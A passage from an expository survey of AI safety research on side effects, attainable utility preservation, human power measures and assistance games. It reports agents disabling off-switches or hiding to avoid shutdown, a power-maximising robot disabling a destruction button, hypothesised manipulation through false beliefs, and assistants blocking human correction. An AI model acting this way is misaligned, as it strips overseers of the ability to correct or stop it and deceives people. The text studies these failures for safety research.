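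The weight $\lambda$ sets how cautious the agent is. Turner and colleagues suggest that it roughly expresses how wrong the designers think $R$ might be. The division does not solve every problem of scale, because a single auxiliary function with very large values would still dominate both sums.

In the example of the free day with three menus, the four goals are the auxiliary reward functions, and the person's attainable value replaces the agent's. Suppose the person will have menu two (visit, work or rest) if the assistant does nothing.

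| Goal | Value under menu two | Change if the assistant switches to menu one (ornaments) | Change if it switches to menu three (comfortable rest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranged shelf | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Visit | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Work | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Rest | 1 | −1 | +0.5 |
| Penalty (sum of the sizes of the changes) | 0 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Penalty divided by the scale of 3 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.83 |

Leaving menu two in place incurs no penalty, which seems right. But the extra half point of comfort increases the penalty for switching to menu three, even though it is a benefit. The result also depends on where the person starts. If they start with menu one, the penalty for switching to menu two is again 4, but the scale is now only 1. The scaled penalty for giving the person the wider choice would therefore be three times the scaled penalty for taking it away. Attainable utility preservation measures how much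 an action changes abilities, so it protects existing abilities, good or bad.

Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well as losses to discourage a robot from avoiding shutdown. Suppose people are about to switch the robot off. If it does nothing, it will soon be unable to achieve anything, so its attainable values are low. If it hides somewhere in the factory, they all stay high. Hiding therefore counts as a gain, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. A penalty on change in either direction would discourage hiding, and would also give the robot no reason to switch itself off when nobody was going to do so.

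### Tests on small grids

Turner and colleagues tested the method in 2019 on five small grids, using 30 randomly generated auxiliary reward functions. The table shows whether each agent got the best possible result.

| What the agent should avoid | Ordinary agent | Relative reachability | Penalty on losses only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
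| Bumping into a person | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disabling its own off-switch | No | No | No | Yes |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back in danger | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The full method succeeded on the off-switch test only when the agent could plan ahead with an accurate model of the grid. A version that learned by trial and error disabled the switch. It compared disabling the switch immediately with doing nothing for one step, after which it could still disable the switch. The two actions left it with nearly the same prospects, so the penalty was tiny.

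The table is weak evidence that measures based on goals are better than measures based on states. The version of relative reachability tested still compared the world with one in which the agent had never acted, and it penalised only losses. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests if it used their baseline and also penalised gains. The tests support those two design choices, which a designer who counts states could make too.

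More surprisingly, five random auxiliary functions were enough. Turner and colleagues took this as a sign that the abilities to achieve different goals are correlated, since otherwise it should take an enormous number of random goals to find one that resembled avoiding damage. Turner later said on the podcast AXRP that he had no formal explanation for the result when he wrote the paper. Informally, he reasoned that a dead agent can't achieve anything and a faster one can probably achieve more of most things.

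When the weight $\lambda$ was above 1, the agent never finished its task. Reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could no longer achieve any of the auxiliary goals. The penalty for finishing therefore equalled the whole scaling term, which left the agent with a negative reward of $1 - \lambda$.

### One arbitrary goal in a larger world

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) moved from the grids, which had dozens of states, to SafeLife, a game with billions. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns reward for building or removing certain cells. Its reward does not depend on the green patterns scattered around the grid, and the researchers measured how badly the agent disrupted them.

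The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into a single number. That number served as the only auxiliary reward, in place of random reward functions, which would have been too hard to learn in a world this large. Nobody chose the number to represent anything in particular.

| Task | Damage to green patterns, compared with an ordinary agent | Task reward, compared with an ordinary agent |
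|---|---|---|
| Build cells, easy version | 27.8% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build cells among more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Build cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |

A cruder method, which penalised every difference from the starting grid, did less damage than this one when removing red cells and when building among more green patterns. But it earned less reward, and usually none when new cells appeared at random. Adding more auxiliary functions did not help in the way the results on small grids had suggested. The results were still good for 2020, and they support the idea that one arbitrary ability can stand in for many others, at least in a game where most damage consists of destroying intricate patterns.

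### Setting the weight during use

In SafeLife, too, the agent stopped moving altogether when $\lambda$ was too high. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, avoid having to choose the weight in advance. They keep the form of the penalty but replace the attainable values with scores from a group of overseers, which can be any programs that rate actions. After each step they adjust the weight:

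$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the harm done at that step, $\alpha$ is the rate of harm the designer will accept, and $\eta$ sets how fast the weight changes. With $\alpha$ and $\eta$ both at 0.1, a violation with $\ell_t = 1$ raises the weight by 0.09 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.01. Nine harmless steps therefore cancel one violation, and over time at most about one step in ten will be a violation. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate stays within the target as long as the agent always has a harmless fallback action and takes it when the weight is high enough.

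They tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that tempt players to lie, steal and betray. One Claude model played, and five smaller ones scored its options for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The table gives averages from ten 100-step runs of one game.

| Target violation rate | Actual rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (no penalty) | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
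| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |

The method also stayed close to its targets in a test with coding agents. But it requires a person to define violations and a program to detect them, whereas the 2019 method required no list of harms. Overman and Bayati point out that controlling an average rate does little to prevent very rare catastrophes.

### From the agent's abilities to other people's

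Attainable utility preservation, as Turner and colleagues defined it, protects the agent's own abilities. If a robot breaks a vase, it is penalized because it can no longer put flowers in the vase, not because its owner can't.

When AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, raised this point, Turner said that convenience was a big part of the reason for measuring the robot's abilities instead of the person's. Designers know what actions a robot can take, but listing what a person can do is much harder. He also said the substitution should limit how much people can lose, as long as they can still correct the robot and it can still do what they really want. But a robot's abilities do not always match a person's. Turner gave the example of a robot that might be able to drink more coffee per minute than its owner. A more worrying case is a robot that locks a person in a room and keeps the key. The robot receives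 almost no penalty because it can still go everywhere it could before, even though the person can no longer do most of what they could.

Turner had also become less hopeful that the method could make very powerful AI systems safe. Even if it worked, he expected competing developers to keep allowing their systems a little more impact. Other researchers still build on the idea. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026), which sets out a research agenda for groups of AI agents, proposes protecting a supervisor's ability to intervene rather than a single agent's options.

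A related method rewards an agent for remaining able to do whatever task comes next. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) draw the future task at random and give the agent a bonus that depends on how quickly it could complete that task. Like relative reachability measured from the starting state, this bonus would lead an agent to take food away from a diner. Krakovna and colleagues therefore give credit only for tasks that would also have been possible by default, for example if the agent had done nothing from the start.

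One argument against attainable utility preservation is that it compares each action only with skipping that action. For example, an agent opens its front door to go to a shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent receives a penalty when it opens the door. The broken vase is then the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. Turner agreed on AXRP that this was a real problem and that he did not yet have a clean solution. The comparison is meant to let people respond to what the agent does, but it treats the wind's effects the same way as people's responses.

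The future-task bonus still depends on what the agent itself could do. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, replaced this with what others could do. When their agent finishes its task in state $s'$, its reward for the final step is

$$\alpha_1 r_1 + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_V P(V)\,V(s')$$

where $r_1$ is the agent's own reward and each $V$ is a value function that someone else might have. These functions can belong to different people or represent different things that one person might want, and $P(V)$ is the probability of each. The *caring coefficients* $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set how much the agent counts its own reward and other people's prospects.

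They tested several versions of this reward in a small world with a workshop and a single key. In one test, two agents were in the world at the same time, and both needed the key to make a box. The considerate agent received a share of the other's reward at every step. Every step subtracted 1 point from the score, so scores closer to zero are better.

| Weight on the other agent ($\alpha_2$) | What the considerate agent does | Its score | The other's score |
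|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other use the key first | −33 | −25 |

Very little consideration is enough to prevent most of the harm. The considerate agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the other agent 90, so returning it is worthwhile once $\alpha_2$ is above 1/90, or about 0.011. It loses 8 points by letting the other agent go first and saves that agent 8, so this is worthwhile only if it gives the other agent more weight than itself.

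Higher weights had stranger effects. In another example, one agent owned a garden and lost 20 points whenever somebody walked through it. The considerate agent walked around the garden when it gave the owner a weight of 1. When the weight was 10, it spent 50 points on a fence, which also forced a third agent to take the long way round.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that different people's rewards may be on very different scales, and that they have not worked out where a realistic set of value functions would come from. Scale matters even for one person. If the four goals of the free day are equally likely, menu two has an average value of 0.75, menu three 0.375 and menu one 0.25. If the comfortable rest were worth more than 3 to someone who wants rest, menu three would have the highest average, although it leaves the person no choice.

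### Goal-attainment capability

Heitzig and Potham avoid this by measuring only whether a person would achieve a goal, so no goal can count for more than 1. Amartya Sen's capability approach to welfare inspired their measure. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) sets out a first version, and their 2026 paper derives a revised one from axioms.

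For a goal $g$, again a set of states, the person's capability from state $s$ is

$$C(s,g) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g \\ 0 & \text{if the episode has ended without reaching } g \\ \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\big[C(s',g)\big] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma_h$ is a discount factor. The calculation works backwards from the end. Suppose a person who wants to see a friend needs two steps to get there and has a 0.8 chance of finding the friend at home. With $\gamma_h$ at 0.9, the capability is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648.

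The average covers what the person would actually do if they had that goal, given how the robot and other people behave. A person who could leave a building by typing a six-digit code, but does not know the code, has almost no capability to leave. Empowerment would still include typing the right code among the things they can do.

Heitzig and Potham give six axioms for capability. For example, capability must be 0 exactly when the person has no chance of reaching the goal, and it must depend only on how likely different courses of events are. The axioms allow a class of formulas, and they say they chose the simplest one for practical reasons.

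### Individual power

*Individual power* combines the capabilities for all the goals in the goal family into one number, measured in bits:

$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

The axioms for this step do more of the work. The main ones are:

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Neutrality | Only the capabilities matter, and not which goals they belong to. Seeing a friend counts the same as an arranged shelf. |
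| Independence | If a person is equally able to achieve some goal in two situations, that goal has no effect on which situation scores higher. |
| Unreachable goals | Adding a goal that the person cannot achieve changes nothing. |
| Reliability | Moving some capability from a goal that is harder to achieve to one that is easier increases power. |
| Delay | Delaying every goal equally does not change which situation scores higher. |
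| Composition | If someone's life has two unrelated parts, the total power is the sum of the power in each part. |

Neutrality, independence and the axiom on unreachable goals, together with the requirement that power rise smoothly with each capability, imply that power depends on a sum over goals. The reliability and delay axioms make each term a capability with an exponent $\zeta$ greater than 1. Composition then requires a logarithm, which turns products into sums.

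The exponent favours reliable attainment because raising a probability between 0 and 1 to a power above 1 shrinks it, and shrinks small probabilities proportionally more. Suppose one person can choose between two goals and is certain to get the one they choose. A second person can choose between two coin tosses, each leading to one of two goals, so they have a 50% chance at any one of four goals. If $\zeta$ were 1, both sums would be 2 and both people would have 1 bit of power. With $\zeta$ at 2, which Heitzig and Potham suggest, the first person still has 1 bit. The second person's sum has four terms of 0.25, which add up to 1, so their power is 0 bits.

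This seems right for coin tosses, but the reliability axiom can also favor changes that make a person less likely to achieve the goal they want. Suppose a person has a 60% chance of achieving one goal if they pursue it and a 40% chance of achieving another. An assistant changes these chances to 90% and 10%. With $\zeta$ at 2, the sum rises from 0.52 to 0.82, so the person's measured power increases. But if they want the second goal, their chance of achieving it has fallen from 40% to 10%. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also allow $\zeta$ to be 1, and describe the choice as one between breadth and peak capability.

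For the three menus, the calculation is simplest if, like Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, we leave out the discount and count no goal as achieved at the start. (Heitzig and Potham require every state to satisfy at least one goal, which keeps power from falling below 0.) The person always gets the option they pick, so every capability is either 1 or 0.

| Menu | Goals the person can achieve | Individual power |
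|---|---|---|
| One: eight arrangements of the ornaments | Arranged shelf | $\log_2 1$ = 0 bits |
| Two: visit, work or rest | Visit, work, rest | $\log_2 3$ ≈ 1.58 bits |
| Three: an especially comfortable rest | Rest | $\log_2 1$ = 0 bits |

Menu two now ranks first. The eight arrangements count once because they all satisfy the same goal, and the comfort of menu three adds nothing because resting achieves the goal with or without it.

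Unreliable options also affect empowerment and individual power differently. Suppose again that the friend cancels half the time. The capability for the visit is 0.5, so with $\zeta$ at 2 the sum is 1 + 1 + 0.25 = 2.25 and individual power falls to 1.17 bits. Empowerment also falls to 1.17 bits if the person goes home to rest after a cancellation, but it stays at 1.58 if they end up alone in a café. Individual power is 1.17 bits in both cases because the person still fails to see their friend half the time.

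Heitzig and Potham also specify how to combine the power of different people. Yang and colleagues had to settle this by weighting the user and the bystander equally. Heitzig and Potham's formula gives extra weight to people with little power. At the setting they chose in 2025, if two people each have 1 bit of power, taking away one person's bit lowers the total no matter how much power the other gains.

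### What the method assumes about people

A robot using this measure needs a model of how people would behave for every goal on the list, but it does not need to know what anyone wants. Heitzig and Potham take this model as given. In the 2025 version, people act partly out of habit and partly by choosing actions that seem likely to work, and a parameter sets how often they choose badly. The people in the model also assume that the robot might take the worst action it has not promised to avoid. Heitzig and Potham say this last assumption is meant to encourage the robot to make promises, not to be realistic.

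Errors in the model make the measure wrong. A robot whose model overstates how well people can find their way around will overestimate their capabilities and have less reason to help. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models, particularly of human behaviour, which would be a kind of wishful thinking.

### Which consequences follow, and which are guesses

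Heitzig and Potham derive several consequences mathematically, each in a very simple situation. One concerns how many options a robot should offer. Suppose each option achieves a different goal, and the person sometimes picks the wrong one. If $\beta$ measures how good they are at choosing, the chance that they pick the right option out of $k$ is

$$\frac{e^\beta}{e^\beta + k - 1}$$

and the robot should offer about $(e^\beta - 1)/(\zeta - 1)$ options. With $\beta$ at 3 and $\zeta$ at 2, that is 19. Eight options would give the person 2.14 bits of power, 19 would give 2.40 and 100 would give only 1.51. A robot that maximised empowerment would keep adding options for as long as it could. But with 19 options the person picks the right one only 53% of the time, which is a lot of mistakes for a measure designed to favour reliability.

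The robot will also sometimes ask for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time and $\gamma_h$ is 0.99. If the robot obeys at once, the person's capability is 0.89. Asking once raises it to 0.964, but asking a second time lowers it to 0.958 because it adds delay and more chances for error. The robot therefore asks once and then obeys. Heitzig and Potham also prove that a robot will commit to a plan in advance if that helps a perfectly rational person predict what it will do.

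The result on off-switches in their model is less reassuring. The robot usually disables a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. It usually leaves a pause button working, but not always. In one simulation, a person had 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it. The robot left the pause button working only if it estimated that the person had less than about a one in eleven chance of pressing it at each step. Turner and colleagues penalised gains so that an agent would have no reason to avoid being switched off, but a robot that tries to increase human power has such a reason whenever it judges itself useful enough.

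Other consequences are only hypotheses. Heitzig and Potham expect such a robot to follow social norms, share resources fairly and be careful about handing people dangerous things. They also think it might give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if that helped them coordinate and achieve more. Individual power would then increase even though people were being manipulated. Heitzig and Potham think it is unclear whether such effects are undesirable, since the robot would produce them only when they increased human power overall. In November 2026, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, are more cautious and do not claim that individual power is a safe objective by itself.

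Heitzig and Potham's two papers include only one experiment, a small one from 2025. A simulated person stood behind a locked door on a grid, and the robot was not told where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without any reward for the person reaching their goal. However, every open square counted as a possible goal, so a measure that only counted reachable squares would have rewarded the same behaviour. Heitzig and Potham say it is crucial to test individual power with real people, but nobody has yet reported such a test.

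## The third view: serve the person's own goal while remaining unsure of it

The robot in an *assistance game* tries to serve the person's actual goal rather than maximise individual power, and it has to work out that goal along the way. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out the version that most later research builds on.

Inverse reinforcement learning means working out a reward function from someone's behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two problems with having a robot watch people and copy what they seem to want. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning might learn to want coffee for itself. Also, a person who makes coffee as efficiently as possible teaches poorly, because they never show the robot where the spare coffee is. In an assistance game, the robot's aim is always to get reward for the person,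 and the person can choose to teach.

### How the game works

The game has two players, a human and a robot. The reward at each step is $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, where $s$ is the state, $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the two players' actions, and $\theta$ describes what the person wants. Only the person knows $\theta$. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value, called a *prior*, which the person also knows. Both players receive the same reward, so the best pair of policies is the one that maximises

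$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

Because the person and the robot share a reward, the person gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, so neither activity needs a separate reward.

The robot learns by applying Bayes' rule to what the person does:

$$P(\theta \mid s, a^H) \propto P(a^H \mid s, \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

The first term on the right is the probability that the person would act this way if $\theta$ were their goal. Observing the action shifts probability toward the goals that make it more likely.

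Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple is worth $1-\theta$, and the robot initially treats every value of $\theta$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The person makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose the person makes two staples if $\theta$ is below a third, two paperclips if it is above two thirds, and one of each otherwise. The last three columns give the expected value of each of the robot's options.

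| What the person makes | Robot's average estimate of $\theta$ | 90 staples | 50 of each | 90 paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1/6 | 75 | 50 | 15 |
| One of each | 1/2 | 45 | 50 | 45 |
| Two paperclips | 5/6 | 15 | 50 | 75 |

A person who knows the robot is watching may act differently. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so that staples are slightly better. Two staples are worth 1.02 to the person, and one of each is worth 1. But if the robot expects people to make whatever they like best, it will respond to two staples by making 90 more, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot will make 50 of each, worth 50. The person therefore does better to make one of each, giving up 0.02 now to gain 4.1 later.

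### Why the assistant waits

In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Rohin Shah and colleagues describe a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice. She is at the office and the robot can't reach her, so it doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. All three pies need the same crust, so the robot makes the crust, waits for Alice to come home, asks which filling she wants, and finishes the pie.

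Suppose the right pie is worth 1, the wrong pie is worth nothing, and waiting for Alice lowers the value of the right pie to 0.8. If the three fillings are equally likely, guessing is worth 0.33 and waiting is worth 0.8. The robot therefore leaves the filling undecided, although it gets no reward for keeping options open. It waits because a guess could ruin the pie Alice wants and she will soon be able to tell it which filling to use. If she were never going to answer, or if the robot could easily swap the filling afterwards, it would have much less reason to wait. It would also stop waiting if it were 90% sure that she wanted apple, since guessing would then be worth 0.9.

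Shah and colleagues contrast this with a system in which one part estimates what the person wants and a separate part acts on the estimate but cannot plan to ask a question later. The estimating part cannot tell which questions will matter, so it might ask Alice something irrelevant, such as where she would like to hide if Martians landed. A robot that plans its questions and actions together asks only about things that could change what it does. It can also learn while it helps. For example, if it sees someone getting out the ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl.

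This reasoning can lead to something very like the measures that count achievable goals. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, study an assistance game in which the assistant learns nothing about the true reward function until the person reveals all of it at once. If the person has a probability $p$ of doing so at each step, the assistant should act until then as if its reward were

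$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}\big[R(s)\big] + p\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*_R(s)\big]$$

with a discount factor of $(1-p)\gamma$. Both averages are over the reward functions that the person might have. The first term is how good the present state is on average. The second is how well the assistant could do from this state once it knew the true reward function. It is an average of attainable utilities, with the goal weights set by how likely each goal is.

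Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli compare this to a taxi driver with no passenger, who waits where many likely trips would be easy to start. If $p$ is 0, meaning the assistant never expects to hear from the person again, the second term disappears. The assistant then does whatever looks best on average and has no reason to keep goals within reach for later.

They used this game to test attainable utility preservation on two of the small grids from 2019, with the true reward function revealed after ten steps. On the grid where the agent could push a crate into a corner, the method did better than an ordinary agent for 78% of 1,000 random reward functions. On the grid where the agent could bump into a person, it did better for only 49%, and the researchers did not know why the results differed. The method did much better on both grids when the true reward function penalised the side effect. When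 they reversed that reward function, the method did only slightly worse than the ordinary agent.

The abilities in this formula are the assistant's, as in attainable utility preservation. Turner and colleagues warn that an assistant trying to increase its own abilities might prevent people from correcting it.

### A larger assistance game

Until recently, researchers could solve only very small assistance games, usually with around ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one with more than $10^{400}$. In it, an assistant helps a player build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, a game about placing and breaking blocks. Only the player can see the blueprint. Both gain a point whenever either of them places or breaks a block correctly, and both lose a point for each mistake.

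The assistant uses a neural network to predict which kind of block belongs at each of the 1,100 positions on the grid and what the player will do next. It then simulates different sequences of actions and chooses one that does well on average under those predictions. A standard method that had to learn to predict and act at the same time built almost nothing, apparently because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points.

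Training the assistant required a simulated player. To build one, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 building sessions and combined imitation of their behaviour with planning. They then compared three assistants, each working with the simulated player on 1,000 houses. One predicted the player's actions and carried them out when it was confident, like an autocomplete tool. Another had extra training to imitate an expert human helper.

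| Assistant | House completed | Player's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the player | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates a human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In a study, human players rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that imitated a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. They particularly liked how it responded to corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

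This was a big step forward for assistance games, although the imitating assistant was a fairly weak baseline because it learned from only nine sessions of expert help. The study is less informative about keeping options open. A player can always break a misplaced block, so a wrong guess takes a few actions to fix and the assistant has little reason to hold back.

The reward is also the same whether the player or the assistant places a block. This is safer than rewarding the assistant only for its own correct blocks, which the researchers also tried. They warn that an assistant rewarded that way might stop the player from building so that it could do the work itself. But the shared reward is no higher when players who enjoy building place the blocks themselves.

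Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way, with chat messages as the actions and a description of the user's task as the hidden goal. The model would then have a reason to ask clarifying questions. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues give the first learning algorithms with proven efficiency for games in which a person and an assistant interact repeatedly. They measure how far the person and assistant fall short of the best joint policies the two could have chosen in hindsight.

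### What happens when the assistant is confident

In an assistance game, options are valuable only as a means to the person's goal. Suppose the assistant has to arrange the free day before it can ask the person anything. It assigns a probability of 0.8 to the person wanting rest, 0.1 each to the visit and work, and 0 to the arranged shelf.

| Menu | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| One: eight arrangements of the ornaments | 0 | 0 |
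| Two: visit, work or rest | 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 | 1 |
| Three: an especially comfortable rest | 0.8 × 1.5 | 1.2 |

The assistant chooses menu three, and the person can no longer see their friend or go to work. It would have chosen menu two if the probability of rest had been low enough. Individual power ranks menu two first in either case, because its calculation doesn't use the probabilities.

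Asking first would protect the other two goals. If the person answered truthfully, the assistant could provide the comfortable rest, the visit or work, whichever they wanted, for an expected value of 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.4. The answer is therefore worth 0.2, and the assistant will ask if the delay or annoyance would do less harm than that. But if the probability of rest is 0.99, the answer is worth only 0.01, and even a small interruption outweighs it. The more confident the assistant is about the person's goal, the less it will do to keep the other goals achievable.

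Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that once a robot can learn nothing more about what the person wants, its best policy is to act as if its average estimate were the truth. In the office example, the robot that saw two staples treats $\theta$ as exactly 1/6, though $\theta$ could be anything up to 1/3.

A defender of assistance games can reply that this is what it means to serve someone. If the probabilities are right, the person will want rest on about eight of every ten such days, and menu three makes each of those days better by 0.5. It makes each of the other two worse by 1, so the person gains 2 overall. An assistant that insisted on menu two would leave them worse off overall to preserve options they seldom use.

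The defender can also say that the person's goal may include choosing for themselves. The reward function can depend on both players' actions, so a visit the person picked can be worth more than one the assistant arranged. If the person valued having a choice at 0.3, menu two would be worth 1.3 and rank first. How much the framework protects choice therefore depends on what the assistant thinks the person wants. If the assistant thought there was only a 50% chance that the person cared about choosing, menu two would be worth 1.15 and the assistant would pick menu three again.

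Many people think autonomy deserves stronger protection than that. A patient who refuses treatment does not normally have to show that they highly value making medical decisions.

### Goals the assistant has not considered

Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of 0, so if the person in the example wants to arrange the shelf, nothing they do will convince the assistant of it.

Their behaviour may even make the assistant more confident in the wrong goal. Suppose they start picking up the ornaments. Under the assistant's model, someone who wants rest would do this one time in ten, and someone who wants the visit or work would do it one time in a hundred. The probability of rest then rises from 0.8 to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.001 + 0.001), or about 0.98. The behaviour should have puzzled the assistant, but it makes the assistant less willing to ask.

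*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* warns that even slight errors in a reward function can have catastrophic results. Du and colleagues point out that switching to empowerment would have fixed the trials in which their goal-inferring assistant blocked the person's goal, because moving the block gives the person more places to go. They suggest combining goal inference with empowerment.

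Another remedy is to consider far more goals. AssistanceZero predicts each block separately, which lets it help with houses it has never seen. This works because houses share many features, which it learned from a collection of houses. Helping a player build a ship would be a harder test.

A long list of possible goals does not help if the person's behaviour doesn't show which one they have. Heitzig and Potham object that assistance games assume the person has a true utility function that the assistant can identify, whereas people's goals may not be identifiable at all. Someone who stays at home all day might want rest, or might want to see their friend but keep putting it off. If the assistant has to learn both what a person wants and how they fall short of it, both explanations can fit everything the person does.

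Shah discussed this problem on AXRP with Filan (2020). Without further information or assumptions, a system that tries to learn someone's goals and biases together can end up with an arbitrary reward function, and acting on that function earns about zero true reward on average. The reply is to supply some of that information or some of those assumptions. For instance, the system could watch the person do a task whose goal it already knows and see what kinds of mistakes they make. It also may not need to settle every question about what the person wants. For example, Alice's robot can make the crust without knowing which pie she wants.

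People may also not yet know what they want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) models a person who chooses repeatedly between options and learns from experience how much they like each one. Assistants that correctly modelled this learning helped most of the simulated people. But an assistant that assumed people already knew what they liked, and only occasionally chose by mistake, could leave them worse off than having no assistant. It treated their early choices as settled preferences, when those choices were partly experiments.

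An assistant could also set aside some probability for goals not on its list, and it would then have no reason to become completely certain that the person wants rest. But to choose between the menus, it would need to estimate how well each one serves a goal that nobody has described. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli acknowledge that the probabilities of different goals are hard to specify, and they see methods such as attainable utility preservation as ways to act reasonably without getting those probabilities exactly right. An assistant that used such a method for unlisted goals would again be protecting a broad range of abilities, at least for the probability it had set aside.

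## Does wide control guarantee that goals can be achieved?

An assistant that cannot list everything a person might want could instead protect whatever the person can bring about. That helps only if control over the world lets the person achieve goals, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved in November 2026 that it need not. A person's empowerment can be arbitrarily high while they have no chance of achieving any goal on a given list. However, people who can reliably achieve a variety of goals must have a certain amount of influence.

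### What behaviour reveals about a goal

The proof connects empowerment and individual power through another quantity, *goal revelation*. Imagine an observer who has a list of goals that a person might be pursuing and watches what happens. Goal revelation is how much the observer learns, on average, about which goal it is:

$$\text{Rev} = I(G;\xi) = H(G) - H(G \mid \xi)$$

Here $G$ is the person's goal and $\xi$ is the *trajectory*, the sequence of states the world passes through. With four equally likely goals, the observer starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. If each goal leads to a different trajectory, watching removes all of that uncertainty, so goal revelation is 2 bits. It cannot be higher, however complicated the world is.

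It can be lower for two reasons. First, people with different goals may behave in the same way. If a hundred goals lead to only two kinds of behaviour, the behaviour reveals at most 1 bit about the goal. Second, different behaviour may lead to the same trajectory, as when one person tries a locked door, another presses a dead switch, and nothing happens either way.

### From achieving goals to having influence

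The main result is a chain of inequalities:

$$B \;\le\; I(G;\xi) \;\le\; I(A \to \xi) \;\le\; \mathcal{E}$$

On the left, $B$ is a lower bound that depends on individual power, and the next term is goal revelation. $I(A \to \xi)$ is the person's *realised influence*, meaning the information that their actions carry into the trajectory given how they actually behave. On the right is empowerment, measured over the whole trajectory and assuming the person can react to events along the way.

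The floor comes from a guessing argument. Suppose four goals are equally likely, no trajectory achieves two of them, and the person achieves whichever one they pursue 90% of the time. An observer can guess the goal by looking at which one came about, and will be right at least 90% of the time. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how uncertain someone can be if they guess that well. Here the limit is 0.63 bits, so goal revelation is at least 2 − 0.63 = 1.37 bits. For $N$ goals the floor is

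$$B = \log_2 N - h(P_e) - P_e \log_2(N-1), \qquad P_e = 1 - \frac{2^{I}}{N}$$

where $I$ is individual power, $P_e$ is the highest error rate consistent with it, and $h(P_e)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with that probability. If $P_e$ is no better than random guessing, the floor is 0.

Goal revelation cannot exceed realised influence because the assistant does not know the goal, so the goal can affect the world only through what the person does. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add up this influence one step at a time, since people react to what has already happened:

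$$I(A \to \xi) = \sum_t I(A_{1:t};\, S_t \mid \xi_{0:t-1})$$

Each term is how much the actions so far help to predict the next state, for someone who already knows the earlier states.

The last inequality holds because empowerment is a maximum over every possible way of acting, including the person's actual behaviour.

An assistant that increases a person's individual power also increases the least influence that person could have. However, each quantity in the chain can be large while the one to its left is 0.

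### Influence over things nobody wants

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use an example to separate empowerment from goal revelation. A person is in a hall with four rooms leading off it and has four possible goals, one for each room. The hall also has a board with seven switches that don't affect any of the goals. A robot can either freeze the switches and leave the doors working, or lock the doors and leave the switches working. The person then has three steps.

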